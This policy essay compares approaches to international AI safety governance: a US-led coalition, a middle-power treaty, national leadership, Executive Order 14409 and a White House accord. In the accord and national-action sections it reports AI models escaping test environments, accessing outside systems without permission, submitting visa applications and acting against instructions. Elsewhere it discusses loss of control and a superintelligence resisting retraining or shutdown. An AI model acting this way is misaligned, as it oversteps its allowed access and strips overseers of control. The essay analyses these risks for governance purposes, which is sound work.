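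In early December 2026, Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only if it was verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He rated the chances as "very low" but thought "we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He also doubted that a halt would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

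Amodei agrees with the people who say nothing works without both superpowers when it comes to a full halt, and he proposes his coalition for everything short of that. But if a halt became necessary, inspectors would need access to the data centres of a government that the coalition had spent years trying to contain.

### Tegmark's objection

MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks the entente strategy would be a disaster for the coalition's own members. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the coalition scales up AI quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will cut corners on safety. One of them will then build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides lose enormously as soon as either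 builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

The argument depends on AGI arriving before reliable ways to control it. Tegmark, whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, says that most alignment work only trains models not to say bad things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids was extremely primitive. He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling them. In 2026 the United Nations panel found that reliable methods were still lacking, which supports him on this point.

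Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", controllable AI that helps with specific tasks, as fast as safety standards allow. Each country would set these standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to prove quantitatively that their systems are safe. As a comparison, he cites jet engines, which fail less than once in a million hours. AGI would stay off the market until a developer could offer such guarantees, and the rules would also cover developing systems that might be uncontrollable. Once the United States and China had each set their own standards, they could harmonise them and jointly press other countries to follow.

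Tegmark's proposal has the advantage of needing no treaty at the start. But like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, it works only if both governments see the technology as more of a danger than a prize. Tegmark is also very confident that China races because the coalition does. If Chinese developers would push ahead anyway, restraint by democracies might only change who develops the technology first.

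One reader who replied to *The Hopium Wars* thought the crucial disagreement was whether loss of control is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarian rule. People who think a lasting dictatorship is more likely will accept a higher risk of accidents to prevent it. Tegmark has since described one camp in AI safety as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes superintelligence is inevitable and its own side should build it.

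### How much time a lead would buy

Amodei's answer to the worry about racing is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, he imagined that the United States was two years ahead and used six months of that lead to make its own systems safe, which would still leave it a year and a half ahead. In an even race it would not have this option, because it would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. He admitted that the approach has trade-offs and might prove futile.

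Chip controls are central to this answer because they let a country widen its lead by slowing its rival down instead of speeding up itself, which would leave less time for caution. This partly addresses Tegmark's objection, which is to scaling quickly. In principle, a coalition could slow down and stay ahead, provided its controls slowed China even more.

The lead would have to be much larger than it is. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so a six-month safety effort could use up most or all of the margin. The company thinks better enforcement could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A six-month effort would use up half of a 12-month lead.

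It is also unclear when the coalition would use its lead for safety work. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. If so, the reasons for keeping the lead this year would apply equally next year, and a company under commercial pressure could keep postponing the safety work unless a government stopped it. Amodei's proposal to let the government block unsafe models would help, but the executive order Trump signed shortly before the leaders met at Évian provided only for voluntary tests.

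The largest difference may be over how long the safety problem will take to solve. Amodei's example allows six months, while Tegmark says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. A lead of a year or two could be enough if the remaining work takes months, as long as somebody compels the leading companies to use the lead for that work and can tell when they have solved the problem. But chip controls couldn't plausibly create a lead of decades, so if the work takes that long, the coalition would eventually have to choose between stopping with China and building something it couldn't control. Bauschard also asks the coalition's supporters why they assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

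Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, but common testing rules would be useful however long it takes. A lead would improve safety only if the coalition gained a margin it doesn't yet have and was willing to use the extra time for that work, and nobody has tested that willingness.

### Who gains from the coalition

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that would profit from parts of this plan. Export controls hold back their Chinese competitors, and limits on distillation protect their products from imitation. Anthropic also wants the US government to promote American AI abroad, so that countries choose American infrastructure before Chinese companies can establish themselves. A ban on selling chips to China reduces revenue for chip designers but not for Anthropic, which buys chips.

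When Amodei's June essay appeared, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, had a similar worry about the standards under discussion at Évian. He said in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (Politico, 2026) that owning and enforcing standards is the way to become unassailable in other countries. Mensch has an interest too, because Mistral competes with the American companies.

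Some of what the executives ask for would cost them money. Mandatory tests could delay a product, and a government with the blocking power Amodei wants could keep it off the market. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so even these requests aren't purely selfless. Still, the executives are more believable when they ask for limits on themselves than on their Chinese rivals, so the case for the chip embargo needs support from people who don't compete with Chinese developers.

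Brookings (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer of standards but make them enforceable. Since nearly all the leading Western developers are American, the US government would have to do most of the enforcing, and the other members would have to trust it to act against its own companies.

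## The case for middle powers acting without either superpower

Allies that rely on the United States to enforce a coalition's rules have little protection if Washington changes its mind. Some writers therefore propose that the middle powers act together first, without either superpower, to press the United States and China into a safety agreement or to depend on them less. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* makes the common argument that both superpowers have put national advantage ahead of cooperation on safety, so the job of building a working international framework falls to Canada, Australia, and countries in Europe and parts of Asia.

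### A bet on someone else's restraint

In 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, modelled how a race to superintelligence might go. They assume that AI comes to do most AI research, which gives the leader the kind of growing lead that Amadori and colleagues describe. The race then ends in one of three ways. One superpower may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome everyone else. People may lose control of the AI. Or the country that is behind may start a major war by attacking its rival's programme before it is too late. An attack is more likely if that country can see how far behind it is, because it then knows that waiting will only weaken its position.

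A middle power can't win this race or stop it alone, so its remaining option is to side with a superpower and hope, which the two organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if the superpower finishes first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. Even if each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 41% (0.8⁴). Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the middle power has little influence over any of them.

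Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, is less pessimistic about aligning with a superpower. It gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy supplies to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data centre project, and got access to advanced models in return. Alignment can be the most rational choice for a country with an urgent security threat or little technical capacity. Chatham House still calls it a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access, and recommends written guarantees and enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse. These precautions would help in a trade dispute, but a superpower with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its guarantees.

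How bad the wager looks therefore depends a good deal on whether AI automates its own research. Conjecture and ControlAI admit that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before then. They still expect trouble for middle powers in that case, because a government loses bargaining power when foreign companies have automated large parts of its economy.

### A treaty to bring the superpowers in

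In late 2025 the same two organisations proposed a binding agreement that middle powers could start on their own to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would take the inspections and limits on training from an existing draft, such as the one by Scher and colleagues, which puts the United States and China in charge from the beginning. Their proposal adds a way for the agreement to grow if both countries refuse to join at first.

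Members of the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons offer precedents for such trade restrictions. The coalition would be a club that becomes more attractive to join as it grows.

A country that did risky AI research outside the inspection system would face penalties that rise with the danger: tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research crosses each red line and what penalty follows, and all members would impose it together. An outsider would then know what it stood to lose, and no single member would stand out as a target for retaliation.

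In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This goes well beyond the usual meaning of self-defence, since the UN Charter refers to cases where an armed attack occurs. Conjecture and ControlAI reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence can be stable because each side can still hit back after an attack, whereas a country that had automated AI research might soon become too strong for anyone to resist, so others would have to act before then. But governments would then be threatening force against a nuclear-armed state, possibly their own ally, because of what they believed was happening inside its data centres.

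None of this would start until the members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, signatories could show each other that they were serious without provoking a superpower they were too weak to influence. As membership grew, each superpower would have a reason to join to isolate the other, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

All this would have to happen fairly early. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation may not stop it.

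### Which countries the threshold requires

The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea would be an obvious starting group. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output at $118.35 trillion in 2025. Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026), which republishes World Bank data, puts the EU's output at $21.24 trillion.

| Member | GDP in 2025 (trillion dollars) | Population (millions) |
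|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.24 | 452 |
| Japan | 4.44 | 123 |
| United Kingdom | 4.00 | 69 |
| Canada | 2.32 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.87 | 52 |
| Together | 33.87 | 737 |
| Share of the world | 28.6% | 9.1% |

The group easily meets the economic half of the test. Its combined GDP is larger than that of the United States, which has about 26% of the world total. But it has less than half the population it needs, a shortfall of roughly 890 million people.

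India could fill that gap alone. It has 1,419 million people, according to CIA estimates republished by PRIA Technologies, and adding it would raise the group to about 26% of world population and 32% of world GDP. Without India, the group would need at least four more large countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together would bring it to only about 19% of world population, and adding Brazil would take it just past 21%. These governments have very different interests, and several may care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it.

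The EU is almost as hard to replace. Without it, the other four countries and India would have only 14% of world GDP. The EU and India could meet both parts of the test alone, with 21% of GDP and 23% of population. They would have ASML's lithography machines but not TSMC's factories or the Korean memory makers. The test measures GDP and population, so a coalition could meet it and still lack much of the hardware that would give it influence over frontier AI.

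The population requirement may be meant to give the coalition wider legitimacy, and it prevents a few rich countries from starting a trade war on everyone's behalf. In practice, it also gives India a near-veto over when the agreement begins.

### Three plans that aim at independence

Other authors propose that middle powers use their strengths mainly to protect themselves. Some also expect this to improve safety, but none of the three plans below depends on stopping superintelligence.

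The most ambitious proposal is a joint project to build frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by an AI governance institute at Oxford, argues that a country without frontier AI has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it uses American or Chinese systems, their owners can copy its data or cut off its access. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Open models help only partly, because they trail the best closed ones and a government could block future releases on security grounds.

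Abecassis and colleagues think the middle powers could afford to build their own models if they shared the cost. They estimate that the leading training run cost $480 million in 2025 and would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 if the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. They estimate that the leading computing cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and would cost about $20.6 billion in 2028 if the cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. A group of rich countries could probably pay for both. But each figure covers only one training run or one cluster, and a frontier company also pays for many experiments, including failed ones. They themselves note that Amodei expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

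Middle powers also start with far less computing power than the United States. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the other G7 countries had the computing power of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, now for up to seven sites, and the first probably won't operate until about mid-2028. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

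Talent looks more promising at first. The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a French researcher who has spent a decade in California, so it is closer to an upper limit on possible recruits than an estimate of how many would move. A project with a public purpose and serious funding might attract some of them, but it would still need American chips, so the US government could slow or stop it.

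A public project's effect on safety is hard to judge. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible one would set a good example and give its members more say over global rules. But it would also add another developer to the race, and if it reached the frontier, its members would have to decide whether to slow down when competitors didn't.

The research organisation Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because it doubts they can catch up. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and suggests that US allies bargain for access. The allies would keep supplying the United States with chips and chip-making equipment. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

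Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. Producing most goods with AI also requires factories, skilled people and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the profit could go to the countries where people use AI. This depends on the competition lasting, which is far from certain if one company automates its research before the others.

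The bargain also needs a credible threat. Forethought says middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China if the United States refuses them access, though it admits this is far outside what governments currently consider. If the threat worked, it would protect the middle powers' independence, but carrying it out could make the race closer and more dangerous and would undo the chip embargo at the centre of Amodei's coalition.

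Later, allies would demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise. They would also ask for superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush middle powers. To rely on that refusal, they would have to know that the United States couldn't retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. Forethought compares checking all this to working out who would win a civil war. An American government would also have to hand over military and political power permanently to an AI, and its voters might think that insane.

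Brookings proposes a much more modest approach called modular sovereignty. Middle powers would build enough capacity of their own to avoid depending on a single supplier, while still buying from American and Chinese companies. They would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports, railways and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the equipment than about its price.

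Governments would create the market mainly through their own purchases. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing even a small part of that to suppliers from member countries would help them more than most subsidies. Countries that contributed money, energy, data or purchases would receive matching rights to the shared technology. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project on AI for robots and industry that has 44 corporate and institutional investors.

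Even this would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions now. Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it would remain exposed to American export rules. The plan does little directly about loss of control in an American or Chinese laboratory, but it would contribute to safety indirectly, because a country with alternatives can more easily disagree with a superpower.

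### Who would take the retaliation

The safety treaty depends on its members staying together while a superpower punishes them. According to Brookings, even a friendly effort to build independent capacity would probably provoke Washington, which could attach conditions to advanced chips, tighten cloud contract terms, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. Washington's brief restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had already shown that access can disappear quickly.

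The State Department may also object to middle powers forming a group at all. Brookings discusses a draft letter from the department, which Reuters reported in August 2026. It would tell 35 governments that they can't combine the Pax Silica declaration with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target seems to be China's new AI organisation, but the draft doesn't name China, and its wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

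A reader commenting on the treaty proposal questioned its assumption that members will absorb retaliation together, which is probably the plan's weakest step. The United States can pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive, and China has its own ways of doing the same.

Suppose the coalition announces an embargo and the United States responds with tariffs on memory chips. South Korea would suffer far more than Portugal, although both had made the same decision. For members to share the damage as well as the responsibility, the others would have to compensate South Korea, perhaps for years, and South Korea would have to trust, before any tariffs arrived, that they would do so. The other members also couldn't easily replace the American troops who help defend South Korea if the United States withdrew them.

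Washington could also offer an exemption to the first country that left. If the five starting members had recruited India, the departure of either India or the EU would take the coalition back below its own threshold. Pressuring just one of the EU's 27 governments could be enough to block EU sanctions, which normally require unanimity.

One of the people behind the proposal called this a good point and said they hadn't had time to address it in the first version. They thought very heavy penalties for defecting might help, but their main answer was that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to tempt leaders with a trade deal if they thought that even the best outcome of the race would be an American superintelligence dismantling their state.

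Conviction of that kind would make a large difference, and it may be the only thing that could hold such a coalition together, but democracies that change governments every few years would find it hard to sustain. Heavy penalties would make a cautious country less likely to join. They would also fall on a defector just when the United States had most reason to protect it.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the proposal is honest about what it would take to change American behaviour from outside. He thinks it also shows why the attempt is hopeless. Members would be threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in a country that had been their ally, with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defected. He cites the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. If a rule became a real burden,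 he expects American developers to ask their government for help and get it. An embargo would require far more of European governments than the AI Act does.

Leicht thinks safety advocates should instead work on each country's own interests, such as defences against AI misuse and a plan for the economic shock. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but that they might do it anyway if the next few years go badly enough.

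The reader who raised bilateral pressure also doubted that sanctions would deter leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The reply was that the plan includes self-defence for this reason. Sanctions might at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The plan would then depend less on economic solidarity and more on military solidarity, which would be harder to maintain against a nuclear power.

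Some measures in the Brookings plan could make retaliation easier to bear, such as stockpiling advanced chips, buying from more suppliers and designing software that can move between cloud providers. Modular sovereignty might therefore have to come before a safety treaty. But Noetra doesn't expect its main robotics model until around the 2030 fiscal year, and the treaty is meant to work before superintelligence is close. Chatham House thinks small groups may coordinate more easily than large and varied ones, but the treaty's population threshold requires a large and varied coalition.

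In a more modest version, middle powers would start negotiations but would not be expected to enforce the result. When another critic insisted that a ban on superintelligence would have to be "US-led or bust", a supporter of the treaty replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start the effort and let the United States take over later. The United States would have much less reason to retaliate against a diplomatic campaign than against an embargo, but it could also ignore the campaign much more easily.

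## The case for national leadership and against binding international rules

A diplomatic campaign aimed at Washington would have to persuade officials who think binding international rules are a mistake, whoever proposes them. These officials believe a country protects itself best by building the strongest AI, testing it at home and letting other countries copy what works. McBride and Thierer (2025) make this case for the United States in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They think dialogue on safety is wise, but they also think a country with a clear lead would be foolish to accept binding limits on its own industry.

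### Why a treaty might punish honest countries

If the United States and China both promised to stop training larger models, and China carried on in secret while the United States complied, the treaty would help China catch up or pull ahead. McBride and Thierer expect something like this because they think governments break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. They also say that safety agreements will never bind illiberal countries. The possibility that AI will automate its own research is one of the best reasons for a treaty, but such automation would also make cheating most tempting, since a few months of secret work might then produce a lead that kept growing.

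The value of binding rules depends heavily on whether violations would be detected. McBride and Thierer accept that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons treaties, because the components are often scarce, very expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI model was also extremely expensive when they wrote in January 2025, but they expected this to change quickly. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the computation needed for a given level of ability may fall by a factor of three a year. Secret work is therefore probably getting harder to hide at the frontier but easier to hide a few years behind it.

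Opponents of binding rules also argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which nobody is likely to grant. This argument is most convincing against a treaty that regulates how models behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relies more on counting chips and measuring training runs, which would expose fewer secrets but still require inspectors on site.

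Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, starts from a similar worry in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other faces limits too. But Wagman thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. McBride and Thierer would presumably reply that neither government will allow the inspections that enforcement requires.

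### Who would write the rules, and how long they would last

McBride and Thierer doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means. They point to research showing that people within a single country disagree about what a well-aligned model looks like, and to China's refusal to sign even a non-binding blueprint on responsible military AI. This is a good objection to treaties about values, such as the convention on AI and human rights that the Biden administration signed, but a weaker one to a limit on training computation, which two governments can measure the same way even if they disagree about free speech.

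They also ask who would get to decide, and worry that other countries might press the United States to give up constitutional protections for speech. Americans who dislike a national AI rule can vote for someone else. Under the institute's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten limits worldwide for thirty days without having been elected by anyone. But national leadership would also subject Canadians, and everyone else outside the leading country, to decisions by officials they didn't elect.

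International bodies may lack expertise in frontier safety or have other priorities. Participants made more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. Someone worried mainly about loss of control could reasonably doubt that a body answering to those governments would focus on that risk.

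Rules also become outdated quickly. If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling threefold each year, a computing limit that takes two years to negotiate and ratify will be nine times too loose when it takes effect. A treaty can let a technical body adjust the limit, but that gives more power to unelected officials. A national government can revise its policy faster, though a later government can drop that policy just as quickly.

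### Leading by example

Supporters of national leadership expect good standards to spread without a treaty, because other countries will adopt the leader's rules along with its technology. The White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025) made it US policy that American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" should be adopted worldwide. McBride and Thierer argue that if American companies don't supply developing countries, Chinese ones will, giving Beijing more influence over how those countries use AI.

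In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at the India AI Impact Summit. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), his remarks covered "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The United States also voted against the UN's expert panel on AI. The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk considers consistent with the administration's positions. The first summit in the series, in 2023, had focused heavily on safety.

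A leading country can evidently get its preferences into international texts without binding itself. It is less clear that this makes anyone safer, because the standard that spreads can be no stricter than the one that country applies at home.

### Executive Order 14409

On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then, some models could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from public use.

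On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which stops short of making the government a gatekeeper. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military and civilian federal systems and to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute patches.

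Another part of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring new models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

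Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has only a consultative role, although its AI centre already had agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to evaluate models before release. The order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find a serious problem during the 30 days. However, they used other powers later that month to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models.

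The administration kept the resulting framework confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Secrecy makes sense for the details of a hacking test, but other governments can't use the framework as a model unless they can read it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

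David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thought the public reaction was becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wanted product liability, rather than a government approval system, to discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Product liability lets people sue a company whose product harms them, which gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict every danger. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no court could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed most of them.

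On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for all AI, so the accord isn't specifically about AI that far exceeds humans. It describes four layers of control but originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

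| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
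| Independent board committee | Oversee the others and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and it applies during training as well as after release. But the reports go to company boards, whereas the order at least offered the government access to the models. The companies set the minimum standards themselves, and these aren't due until a month after the auditors are hired. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for a January meeting of the board committee, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

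Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop best practices, and the text leaves room for later laws. A company that ignored the accord today would break no new law, but it would risk damaging its reputation and angering the president, which may matter quite a lot to a firm that depends on federal goodwill.

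### What one country can do alone

Some protection needs no foreign agreement. A hospital that patches a flaw in its software is safer from criminals and foreign governments, and if the software is widely used, hospitals abroad can install the same patch. A government can test its own companies' models before release. It can also test foreign models that anyone can download or use, as American officials did with DeepSeek's.

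A leading country can also publish safety methods. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators would help developers in Beijing as well as San Francisco, since both want to keep control of what they build. National bodies can also act quickly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model that was being tested submitted visa applications.

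The United States can achieve more alone than any other country because it has most of the world's AI compute. Mandatory domestic tests would cover most frontier development without other countries' agreement. McBride and Thierer's argument about cheating doesn't rule out such tests, provided they delayed American companies by less than their lead. The administration has chosen voluntary measures instead, and mandatory national ones would not share all their weaknesses.

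A country acting alone cannot prevent an accident in another country's laboratory. No foreign developer signed the accord, and a Chinese company is unlikely to offer the National Security Agency early access to its models. If such a company lost control of a system, even good American audits would not have prevented it. Strong network defences might limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would help much less against a contagious disease that someone abroad had designed with AI, or against a superintelligence. Countries far from the frontier are even less able to protect themselves, because they can't follow the advice to lead.

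### Whether rivals would speed up

Trying to stay ahead could also make a foreign accident more likely. Tegmark expects China to respond by speeding up, which could leave both countries less time to work on safety. Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that the race itself is the danger, and cites AI agents that acted against instructions and hacked into companies. Hyams wrote just before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in Washington, and wanted the two countries to make safety a shared priority.

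McBride and Thierer reply that China and other rivals have no plans to stop developing AI. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who concludes that the United States has "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead of them". This reply is strongest if China is already going as fast as it can.

China probably isn't racing to build human-level AI, because it doesn't seem to have pooled its computing power or made that goal its top priority. An all-out American effort could push it to do both. But for now, China's shortage of advanced chips limits how much it could speed up, which makes such an effort less risky than it would be against an equally equipped rival.

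The reply also depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported, on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese competitors at the time, but American competitors were close behind. The US government could slow that domestic race by law, without negotiating with any other country.

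The United States can't keep China short of chips on its own, because doing so also depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers. A country that rejects binding treaties so that it can stay ahead still has to persuade other governments to limit their own companies' trade.

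## How many countries must join before the danger falls

People who say that AI safety must be global usually assume that one careless country outside an agreement can undo the protection it gives, while supporters of coalitions assume that partial agreement gives partial protection. Simple mathematical models can show what would have to be true for each side to be right, but they can't settle the question because nobody knows the real probabilities.

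### When any developer's accident harms everyone

Imagine that three powers develop frontier AI and each has some chance of causing a global catastrophe. The world stays safe only if all three avoid one. If the accidents are independent, so that one power's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that the world stays safe is the three separate chances of safety multiplied together. Writing pᵢ for the chance that power i causes a catastrophe:

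total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose a careless power has a 10% risk and a careful one a 1% risk. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones could be far higher or lower.

| Careful powers | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| One | 1 − 0.99 × 0.9² | 19.8% |
| Two | 1 − 0.99² × 0.9 | 11.8% |
| All three | 1 − 0.99³ | 3.0% |

No minimum number of powers must join before the danger falls. Each power that becomes careful lowers the total risk by seven to nine percentage points, and two careful powers achieve nearly two-thirds of the reduction that all three would. On these assumptions, a partial coalition is clearly worth having. But even if its members posed no risk, the world would still face a 10% risk from the power outside it.

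The assumption that accidents are independent makes coalitions look more effective, and it may be wrong. Developers build similar systems by similar methods, so their accidents could share a cause. In the extreme case, one unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, decides the outcome for everybody, and being careful only lets a power handle a somewhat harder problem. Any problem too hard for a careful power is then too hard for careless ones, so the total risk equals the risk of the least careful power. It would be 10% with three careless powers, stay at 10% after two of them reformed, and fall to 1% only once the third did. Under this weakest-link reasoning, safety does have to be global. The truth is presumably between this extreme and full independence, since some accidents would come from one company's own mistakes.

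Small risks also add up. Thirty independent developers with a 1% risk each would create a total risk of 26%, almost as much as three careless powers. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of capability, so a coalition that includes every dangerous developer today might not include them all in five years.

The figures so far assume that the outsider behaves the same whatever the others do. If it sees its rivals slow down and decides to race, its own risk goes up. With two careful powers at 1% each, the total risk exceeds the original 27.1%, when no power was careful, once the outsider's risk passes about 25.6%, more than two and a half times its original level. A smaller increase would reduce the coalition's benefit without cancelling it.

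The evidence on how an outsider would react is rather artificial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players took less care once they fell behind. A coalition that slowed its own AI development would give an outsider less reason to feel behind, but one that also cut off the outsider's chip supply would give it more.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If one laboratory slows down, the others may speed up or slow down, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every laboratory keeps if the world survives. In Gan's main example, a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals, while a large one makes them slow down somewhat. One laboratory's restraint therefore helps, but much less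 than a rule for all of them.

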